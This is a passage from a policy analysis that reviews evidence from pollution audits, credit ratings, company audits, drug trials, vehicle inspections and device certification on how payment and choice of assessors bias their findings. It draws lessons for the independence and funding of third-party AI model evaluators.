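The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission to change the scheme. Random assignment and fixed fees, which the plants pay, took effect across the state in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulators can influence who audits a plant.

On-site back-checks had still not begun by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Board officials were reviewing the reports instead. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, suggests the reason could be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The board also has no good basis for an accuracy bonus without repeat measurements.

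Gujarat adopted a different system from the one the researchers tested, so we can't judge from the trial how well it works. Random assignment costs little once the software exists, but back-checks need money and skilled people every year. A fund for AI evaluation would face the same temptation to leave out back-checks. It could set aside money for them before commissioning its first evaluation.

Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but had changed nothing by 2019. Neither state had a body of outside auditors to assign. In August 2025, India issued national Environment Audit Rules that assign work to registered auditors at random, according to TaxTMI. A legal analysis, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

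### Letting the people at risk choose

A laboratory experiment can vary only who chooses the auditor, whereas the Gujarat trial changed the choice of auditor, the fee and the checks together. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets that differed in who could hire and fire the auditor. Because they knew what each auditor had seen, they could directly measure how often auditors gave up their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them.

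The result supports the idea that the choice of auditor matters in itself, although people in a laboratory play for small sums and have no careers to protect. The result also depends on what the people choosing the auditor want. An investor who relies on a false report loses money, but an investor in an AI company might profit from a lenient evaluation that allows an early release. Customers, insurers and public bodies are more like the investors in the experiment, because they lose more when a model fails.

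Greater independence may mainly benefit the auditors. In the laboratory market described in *Do Investors Benefit from Increased Auditor Independence and Auditor Expertise?*, people traded assets that auditors had certified. Sellers greatly overvalued independent and expert auditors at first, then valued them less as they saw the results. Auditors captured most of the gains from greater independence and expertise, especially when sellers knew much more than buyers. In AI evaluation, developers know far more than anyone else and few evaluators qualify as independent, so a rule requiring independence could raise fees a good deal. This is another reason to agree on prices before the requirement takes effect.

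### Experts who lean towards their side

An assessor can also lean towards a client without meaning to. In court cases, experts hired by the defence and by the prosecution often disagree in ways that favour the side that hired them. Lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them, so this doesn't prove that being hired changes an expert's judgement.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files and score each offender on two standard measures of risk. The files covered four offenders, according to Frontline's *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts*. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

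Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, even though both groups had the same files and scoring systems. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 80% of the prosecution's experts rated the offender as more dangerous than the average defence expert did.

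Most of the experts didn't think they were biased. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with others. When asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, participants typically named people in a different line of work, Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. So an evaluator's sincere statement that a developer's money doesn't affect its judgement is weak evidence.

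Court experts know that one side in a dispute has hired them, which may make them more loyal than an evaluator would be to a developer. But they had established scoring systems, while AI evaluators often have to decide without one whether a model's odd behaviour was a harmless mistake or an attempt to deceive. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, Palo Alto University's summary of related research, suggests that experts' loyalty to their side matters more when the evidence has weaknesses. If so, a developer's influence would do the most damage when test results are ambiguous.

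Hiding the client's identity from graders should reduce this kind of bias more than a holdback or bonus would. One team could run the tests, and another could grade the model's responses without knowing who paid or which company built the model. This is feasible for written responses with identifying details removed. It is much harder for embedded evaluators, who see the client every day.

### Small gifts

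In the experiments in *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), a decision-maker chose between products from two producers on behalf of a client, who bore the consequences. A producer could sometimes give the decision-maker a small gift. The gift gave no information about the product and did not depend on the choice that followed.

Decision-makers favoured the producer that had given them a gift, even at the client's expense. They understood that the gift was meant to influence them. They treated producers worse if those producers could have given a gift but didn't. Neither disclosing the gift nor limiting its size solved the problem.

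Computing credits could have a similar effect. Even if the developer can't withdraw them, the evaluator may feel indebted to the developer. A pooled fund should reduce this feeling, because the evaluator has no particular developer to thank. Credits that an evaluator needs for the test itself may seem less like a gift than credits for its own research, though the experiments didn't compare the two. Several people usually share the work of an AI evaluation, so one person's gratitude may affect the result less than it did in the laboratory.

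Disclosure can even mislead people about an auditor's independence. *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) tested disclosure of the fees auditors earn from clients for other services. Markets worked less efficiently when the disclosures gave investors a false impression of the auditor's independence than with no disclosure. A reader who learns that an evaluator uses free credits may likewise distrust a sound report, and may trust a biased one from an evaluator with no payments to declare. Disclosure takes little effort and is still worth having, but it works best alongside evidence of how accurate the evaluator's past reports were.

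### How far the results carry over to AI

Gujarat's old system left a lot of room for improvement, because auditors often reported pollution levels they hadn't measured. There is no comparable evidence that the leading AI evaluators invent results. Their known problems are short testing periods, limited access and ambiguous findings, so new payment terms are unlikely to cut false reports by anything like 80%. The terms could still affect how hard evaluators look for problems and how plainly they report them.

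Random assignment also needs several evaluators who can do the same job. The Gujarat trial began with 42 audit firms, and any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. If only two organisations can test a model for a certain biological danger, a public body can still make the choice instead of the developer, but choosing at random adds little. Learning a developer's systems takes much longer than preparing for a one-day visit to a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors must spend heavily to get to know a client.

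The fixed fee is easier to copy. The researchers calculated it from the board's price list for taking and analysing samples, then added a small margin. AI evaluation has no such list, but a fund could set a daily rate based on specialists' salaries and reimburse computing costs separately.

The back-checks relied on a quantity that two people could measure with the same equipment. Pollution varies from day to day, but the resulting errors tend to even out over many readings. In the first year, 163 plants in the reformed system filed reports, about nine plants for each of the 18 firms. With three visits and eight main pollutants, a typical firm would have had more than 200 readings, of which the colleges would have repeated about 40. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completes 20 evaluations a year would have only four repeated, which is too few to rank evaluators fairly.

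An accuracy bonus therefore suits standard benchmarks, where each evaluation produces hundreds of answers that someone else can score again. For open-ended searches, the buyer could have a second team review the records and repeat selected parts, then consider any serious faults when deciding whether to give the evaluator more work. The checkers also need to be independent of the evaluators. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the checking belonged to a separate class of auditor that never competed to audit these plants, but the researchers still worried that checkers and auditors might eventually collude. Government institutes could check AI evaluations, as long as they don't also pay the evaluators or compete with them for work.

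Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. A more honest AI evaluation may change nothing if the developer can release the model anyway. Where no regulator has the legal power to block a release, the evaluation contract could state in advance which findings would delay it and who would decide whether the model had met the conditions for release.

Murrie's experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with AI evaluators. Researchers could give them identical records of a model's behaviour, tell half that the developer had commissioned the work and half that a public body had, and compare their judgements. The researchers would need fewer than 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.85 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 200, which could be a large part of the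 specialised workforce.

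## Records from credit ratings, company audits and drug trials

Experiments like the one in Gujarat are rare, so most evidence about paying assessors comes from the records of older markets. Those records cover decades, with real fees and careers at stake, but nobody assigned the payment terms at random. If borrowers that pay a credit rating agency more also get better ratings, the agency may be favouring them. But they may also be safer borrowers, or they may have moved to an agency that already thought well of them.

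Researchers try to separate these explanations by finding two assessors who judged the same thing on different terms, or one who changed terms while another didn't. They also use statistical controls, which in effect compare borrowers of similar size, profit and debt, but these can't account for differences that nobody recorded. To show that ratings became less accurate, and not just higher, researchers need later facts, such as which borrowers failed to repay.

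### Charging the borrower instead of the investor

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who could pass them on to people who hadn't paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) mentions that the switch to charging issuers (the companies that borrow by selling bonds) coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

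Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher, on average, than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. That increase lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

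Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a recession or any other change that affected all bonds can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or had lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports more favourable results from the same switch. Optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and those agencies became better at predicting default than investor-paid ones. Issuers may share more information with agencies they pay, so some bonds may have deserved their higher ratings. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found doesn't rule this out, because inside information is probably also most useful for judging risky borrowers.

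Both effects could have occurred, with issuers giving S&P better information and S&P resolving doubts in their favor. An AI developer may likewise share more with an evaluator it has hired. A buyer who takes over paying the evaluator should secure the evaluator's access in a separate agreement. Otherwise, the report may be more independent but based on worse information.

### Favours for the biggest clients

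The market for structured debt resembles AI evaluation more closely. A bank bundles loans such as mortgages and sells slices of the bundle, called tranches, that carry different amounts of risk. A few issuers dominated this market and kept returning to the same three rating agencies.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, nearly all of them European. They counted each agency's rating of a deal as a separate case, which gave 1,404 cases. For each, they added up how much debt the agency had rated for that issuer in the surrounding 12 months. They then compared the ratings that the same issuer received from agencies to which it gave different amounts of business. Bank of America, for example, brought S&P $157 billion of debt to rate over the period and Fitch $89 billion, while Royal Bank of Scotland brought each of them $164 billion. An issuer's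 general skill or reputation can't explain differences between its own ratings from different agencies. Efing and Hau also controlled for guarantees, cash reserves and the share of loans in arrears.

Efing and Hau converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors normally charged on debt with those ratings, which averaged 0.10 percentage points. When an agency did about four times as much business with the issuer, its ratings implied extra interest about 0.04 points lower. They describe this as a 41% improvement, reading a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 34%.

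The favours were larger for complicated deals, where outsiders would have found them harder to spot, and during the boom of 2004 to 2006. Efing and Hau also quote a US Justice Department complaint that S&P consulted its client relationship managers when discussing rating criteria. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage products, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). An AI evaluator could at least keep the people who negotiate contracts out of decisions about methods and findings.

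One weakness of the comparison is that an issuer might have brought an agency more business because the agency's methods happened to suit its products, even if the agency did it no favours. Better evidence of lost accuracy comes from India. Regulators there began in 2010 to require agencies to disclose other business with the companies they rated, as Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* explains. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker used these disclosures to compare agencies' ratings of the same companies. Agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them, and those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

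A rating agency's owners, as well as its clients, can influence its ratings. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these shareholders had important stakes. An AI evaluator that raises money from a developer's investors could face similar pressure even if the developer pays it nothing.

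Investors who pay for ratings also have preferences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the positions their investor clients hold, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. But Efing and Hau cite research in which an agency paid by subscribers produced more accurate and timely ratings than Moody's. The two agencies differed in more than who paid them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a change of terms within one agency.

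### A third agency gains ground

Adding assessors is a popular remedy for a concentrated market, but some theories of reputation and rating shopping predict that it makes ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn tested this prediction using the growth of Fitch, which challenged Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport.

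Becker and Milbourn used data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in industries where Fitch gained more. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) was associated with company ratings 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step. The estimate fell to about one in nine when they followed the same companies over time, and for individual bonds it was one bond in 17.

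Ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safer, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, so the decline was probably due to worse ratings rather than to defaults being harder to predict.

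Other researchers disagree. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The effect of competition may depend on how the newcomer competes, so a fund that trains new AI evaluators shouldn't assume their arrival will make reports more honest.

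Rating shopping probably didn't cause the changes that Becker and Milbourn found. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The agencies can rate these bonds without the issuer's help because companies with public bonds publish detailed accounts. Issuers of structured debt, however, could avoid a rating by withholding information. AI developers can likewise prevent evaluation of an unreleased model, but once it is on sale, evaluators could test it and publish the result without the developer's consent.

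### Assigning the raters

The US Senate voted in May 2010 to stop issuers of structured debt from choosing their first rating agency. The amendment, proposed by Senator Al Franken, passed by 64 votes to 35, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*. A new board would have assigned the agencies and considered methods such as a lottery or rotation. The amendment would have barred issuers from requesting a particular agency, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*.

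According to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*, S&P objected that assigning raters could reduce competition, make opinions more uniform, and lead investors to think the government had endorsed the ratings. Senator Christopher Dodd, the bill's main author, thought assignment had merit but needed more study. S&P's worry about endorsement applies to AI too, since readers may trust a government-assigned evaluator more than its methods deserve. Uniformity is a danger only if the assigning body also dictates methods.

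The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the assignment system and then adopt it unless another system would serve investors better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. SEC staff completed the study in December 2012. They compared assignment with wider sharing of information among rating agencies and with new ways to pay them, then recommended a roundtable, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but did not adopt an assignment system.

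The credit rating record therefore shows how easily assignment can stall, but not whether it works. The law let the regulator decide whether to adopt assignment, and the regulator always had an alternative. A scheme for AI evaluators would be harder to postpone if assignment began automatically on a fixed date.

### Four audit firms instead of five

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large companies. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office found that the four audited 98% of the more than 1,500 American public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. A company often has fewer than four firms to choose from, because it can't readily hire one that already does its consulting or audits its main rival.

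Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, roughly half of it for non-audit work. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying documents, and clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

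The threat of losing clients is supposed to keep auditors honest, but it hadn't been enough at Andersen, whose clients left only afterward. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had almost nothing to gain from leniency and its entire business to lose. Enron mattered much more to the Houston office and the partner who led the Enron audit. An AI evaluator with many clients should therefore also check how much each team and team leader depends on one developer.

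Andersen's collapse also made it harder to punish the remaining large audit firms. KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and outside monitoring instead of a trial that might have left only three large firms. A buyer with two qualified AI evaluators similarly can't credibly threaten to drop one over a single poor report, so it needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use.

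### Why a 15% limit needs seven clients

Auditors' ethical codes limit how much a firm may depend on one client. Under the international code, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running must tell the company's board and have another accountant review the audit. If the dependence lasts five years, the auditor normally has to resign. The British standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that is likely to regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's fees.

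With n equal clients and no other income, each client provides 1/n of the evaluator's income. Staying within a 15% limit therefore takes at least seven clients, who would provide 14.3% each, and a 10% limit takes ten. If one developer pays twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator needs 13 clients instead of seven to stay within 15%.

An evaluator that did equal work for each of the six developers who signed the White House document would still need some other income, and one with fewer clients would need much more of it.

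| Equal developer clients | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 85% | 90% |

Government contracts and donations could fill the gap. A pooled fund could too, provided that the rule is based on who can withdraw the money rather than where it came from. A limit on fees also doesn't cover access and computing credits. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free, so it would score zero and pass. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which should include such benefits.

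Research hasn't identified the share of an auditor's fees from one client above which the auditor begins to yield to that client. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditors. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured fees and profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' warnings that a client might go out of business. Some studies find that auditors are more cautious with large clients. Companies choose both their auditors and how much consulting to buy from them, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of financial dependence. The 10% and 15% limits are sensible precautions,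 but an AI evaluator just below them isn't necessarily independent.

### Consulting bans, rotation and joint audits

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The ban removes one way a client could reward leniency, and it stops auditors from reviewing systems they designed themselves. Companies still pay their auditors, though, and the ban can further narrow their choice of auditor. A similar ban for AI evaluators would mainly affect large consulting firms such as Accenture.

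The same law requires the partners who lead and review an audit to be replaced after five years. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer if the company invites new bids or uses two auditors. Supporters hope that a new firm will notice problems the old one missed, and that a firm due to leave will have less reason to please the client. Opponents point out that the new firm has to learn the client's business from the beginning.

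Italy has the longest experience with compulsory rotation of audit firms, which it introduced in the 1970s. Appointments lasted three years, and a company could renew them twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found better audits in the last three years, when the firm could not be renewed. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Cameran, Francis and colleagues, also found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change, and linked this to the cost of changing firms. New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year.

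Both explanations fit the same pattern, because an auditor knows the client best in its last term, but they lead to different advice for buyers of AI evaluations. If the hope of renewal made audits worse, a buyer should offer one long term without renewal. If inexperience with the client made them worse, the buyer should avoid changing evaluators. A single term of several years works fairly well under either explanation, and rotating the people within an evaluator would cost less than replacing the organisation.

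In a joint audit, two firms share the work and sign the same report. France requires this for companies that publish group accounts, and the rule has helped smaller firms such as Mazars win work from large companies. Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005. Holm and Thinggaard's *From joint to single audits* found no clear difference in audit quality after the change. A second auditor may add little if each firm checks only its own half. Two AI evaluators would learn more about each other's accuracy if they separately tested some of the same dangers and then compared results.

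### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Levies on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so an audited company can't choose its auditor's inspector. The board examines a selection of the largest audit firms' audits every year.

Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, all with foreign clients listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence from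 Gujarat that auditors report more carefully when somebody might check their work.

Inspectors of company audits usually read the auditor's files and check whether the evidence supports the opinion, rather than repeating the audit. In 2023, they found serious gaps in the evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, although they mostly pick risky audits and a gap doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The same method would suit AI evaluations that nobody can repeat exactly, provided that the inspector also sees the records of abandoned tests.

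### Who sponsors the trial

Makers of drugs and medical devices pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review in the Cochrane Library, covers 75 papers that compared such trials with independently funded ones. It reports results as risk ratios, where 1 means that sponsorship makes no difference.

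| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 in 100 independent trials found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in 100 industry trials did. The figures on harms come from only four papers and are too imprecise to show a difference either way. The last row, which is particularly relevant to AI evaluation, suggests that some sponsored papers drew more favourable conclusions than their own data supported. A system card that summarises an evaluator's findings without publishing them could also be more favourable than those findings support.

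Companies may sponsor better products, since they have a reason to abandon a weak drug before paying for a large trial. This probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of the results in Heres and colleagues' (2006) review of direct comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs. In 90% of the trials with a company sponsor, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Rival companies' trials of the same two drugs sometimes reached opposite conclusions, which can't both be right.

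Poor technique doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Industry trials did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A sponsor can still compare its drug with a weak competitor, set the rival drug's dose too low or measure the outcome on which its own product does best. An AI developer could get a similar result by letting an evaluator test only for dangers the model is unlikely to show. A buyer should therefore look at who chose the tests as well as how carefully the evaluator ran them.

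Sponsors can also leave failures unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had received the results of all 74 registered trials. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had to register them with the agency beforehand. A register that listed each AI evaluation before testing started would let readers see which reports never came out.

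Some sponsors provide the drug or device free and leave a university or public body to pay for the trial. The Cochrane review's main ratios don't show the separate influence of free supply. If the company objects to their plans, researchers can buy an approved drug elsewhere, but only the company can supply an experimental one. Similarly, only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

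## Records from vehicle tests, factory audits and device certification

Vehicle emissions tests show how assessors behave when the paying client wants leniency and suffers little of the resulting harm. A driver whose polluting car wrongly passes loses almost nothing, because other people breathe most of the exhaust, whereas an investor who trusts an inflated credit rating can lose money. An AI developer may be in a similar position to the driver's if most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

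### Why garages helped cars pass

In California, private garages and car dealers tested vehicles, and owners could choose any of them. The garages also sold repairs, so they could have made money by failing cars. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that they generally helped cars pass instead. An inspector could warm up the engine before measuring the exhaust or overlook a worn part.

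State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) reports that private inspectors failed only about 20% of vehicles, when the roadside tests suggested about 40% should have failed. The exception was newer cars whose repairs were under warranty. Dealers failed these cars as often as the officials did, presumably because a failure cost the owner little.

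Hubbard's 2001 paper explains why leniency was profitable. Hubbard looked for earlier test records for 7,519 vehicles tested at 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno in late 1992, and found them for about a third. Among owners who had used one of the 29 firms in 1990, 72% of those whose cars had passed went back to the same firm, compared with 56% of those whose cars had failed. Over the long run, failing one more vehicle a month cost a firm about $98 a month in test revenue. Hubbard's evidence didn't support the alternative explanation that owners switched because they had learned something about their car from the failure.

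Drivers also avoided firms that failed many other people's cars. Regulators kept the failure rates private, so drivers apparently learned which firms were strict by word of mouth. AI developers are few and their staff often know each other, so they could probably find out which evaluators are lenient more easily than drivers in Fresno could.

Stricter standards don't solve this problem if inspectors have enough discretion. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which legitimate repairs couldn't explain.

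### More garages, more passes

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues tested whether competition makes inspectors more lenient, using 28 million computerised vehicle tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one and compared pass rates, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area.

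Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

Stations don't choose their locations at random, so something other than competition might have raised pass rates in areas with many stations. Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Having more stations nearby didn't raise their pass rates, which makes another explanation less likely.

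The other comparison uses a rule that changed with the car's model year. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets some of the car's internal checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older ones. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for older cars and had almost no effect for newer ones. Competition therefore mattered more where inspectors could manipulate the result more easily. In AI evaluation, manipulation would be easier in open-ended searches and ambiguous findings than in standard benchmarks.

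New York's fixed prices help explain why stations competed in this way. The state set the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station couldn't offer a cheaper test, but it could attract customers with an easier one and then sell them repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing one model of Jeep cost more than $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the station the next year.

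Gujarat paid factory auditors a fixed fee and assigned them at random, whereas New York let drivers choose who tested their vehicles. If a regulator sets standard prices for AI evaluations but lets developers choose their evaluators, evaluators could likewise compete on leniency.

New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Most new stations were struggling to survive, and 40% closed within a year. A new station with no rivals nearby had a pass rate nearly one percentage point lower than an established station's. Bennett and colleagues estimate that new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four rivals. New stations may therefore have trouble staying strict in a crowded market.

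The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the stations in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues found leniency despite this enforcement, so occasional checks aren't always enough to offset the value of a loyal customer.

### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Brands have some reason to want auditors to find these problems, because a scandal at a supplier can damage their reputation. But the audits can still fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits, at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier.

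Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded | Statistical evidence |
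|---|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer | Strong |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer | Moderate |
| Best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 2% more | Strong |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 6% more | Strong |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more | Strong |
| Unannounced visit | 3% more | Too weak to tell |
| An auditor had a graduate degree | No clear difference | Too weak to tell |

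Experience also helped, though each extra year added less than the one before. The statistical associations are fairly secure, because the main patterns hardly changed when Short and colleagues left out audits by a single person, each factory's first audit, or audits under outside certification schemes.

The causes of these results are less certain. Nobody repeated the audits, so a lower count could mean that the auditors missed something or that the factory had improved. Brands nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing company said that this decision didn't depend on the factory's record. But a brand could have passed the cost on to a factory around the time its conditions improved. The reasons for the gender results are also speculative. In interviews, auditors suggested that the mostly female workers may speak more openly to women.

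The 8% gap is small compared with the effect of the Gujarat reform. The two studies measured different things, but one likely reason for the difference is that brands usually controlled factory audits even when the factory paid, whereas Gujarat's plants had chosen their own auditors. If so, developers could pay for AI evaluations without much damage to quality, as long as someone else chose the evaluator and set the terms.

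Auditors' training may matter as much as who pays them. Short and colleagues calculate that an audit team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The difference associated with who paid was 0.6 violations. A buyer of AI evaluations should therefore ask who will do the work and how they were trained. Several auditing companies told Short and colleagues that clients could influence the choice of auditors but rarely tried.

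Sending the same auditor back saves time because they already know the factory and its managers. When auditors are scarce, this may be worth recording 4% fewer violations. Adding one new person to each returning team would be a cheap compromise, though Short and colleagues didn't test it.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

In the European Union, an organisation called a notified body has to certify a higher-risk medical device before the manufacturer can sell it. National governments authorise these organisations, many of which are private companies. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

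Certification did not catch a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

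The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect business records or test devices, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. In 2021, a Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

Critics blamed the fraud on manufacturers paying their certifiers. That may have contributed, but a certifier paid by the government could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and ignored the purchasing records. An AI developer could similarly deceive evaluators by giving them a safer version of a model than the one it sells. Evaluators therefore need the right to check which model they are testing, whoever pays them.

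The EU tightened supervision in 2013 and adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which took full effect in 2021. Every certifier had to apply for authorisation again and pass an assessment by national and EU experts. Certifiers now have to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years. The same lead auditor generally can't audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

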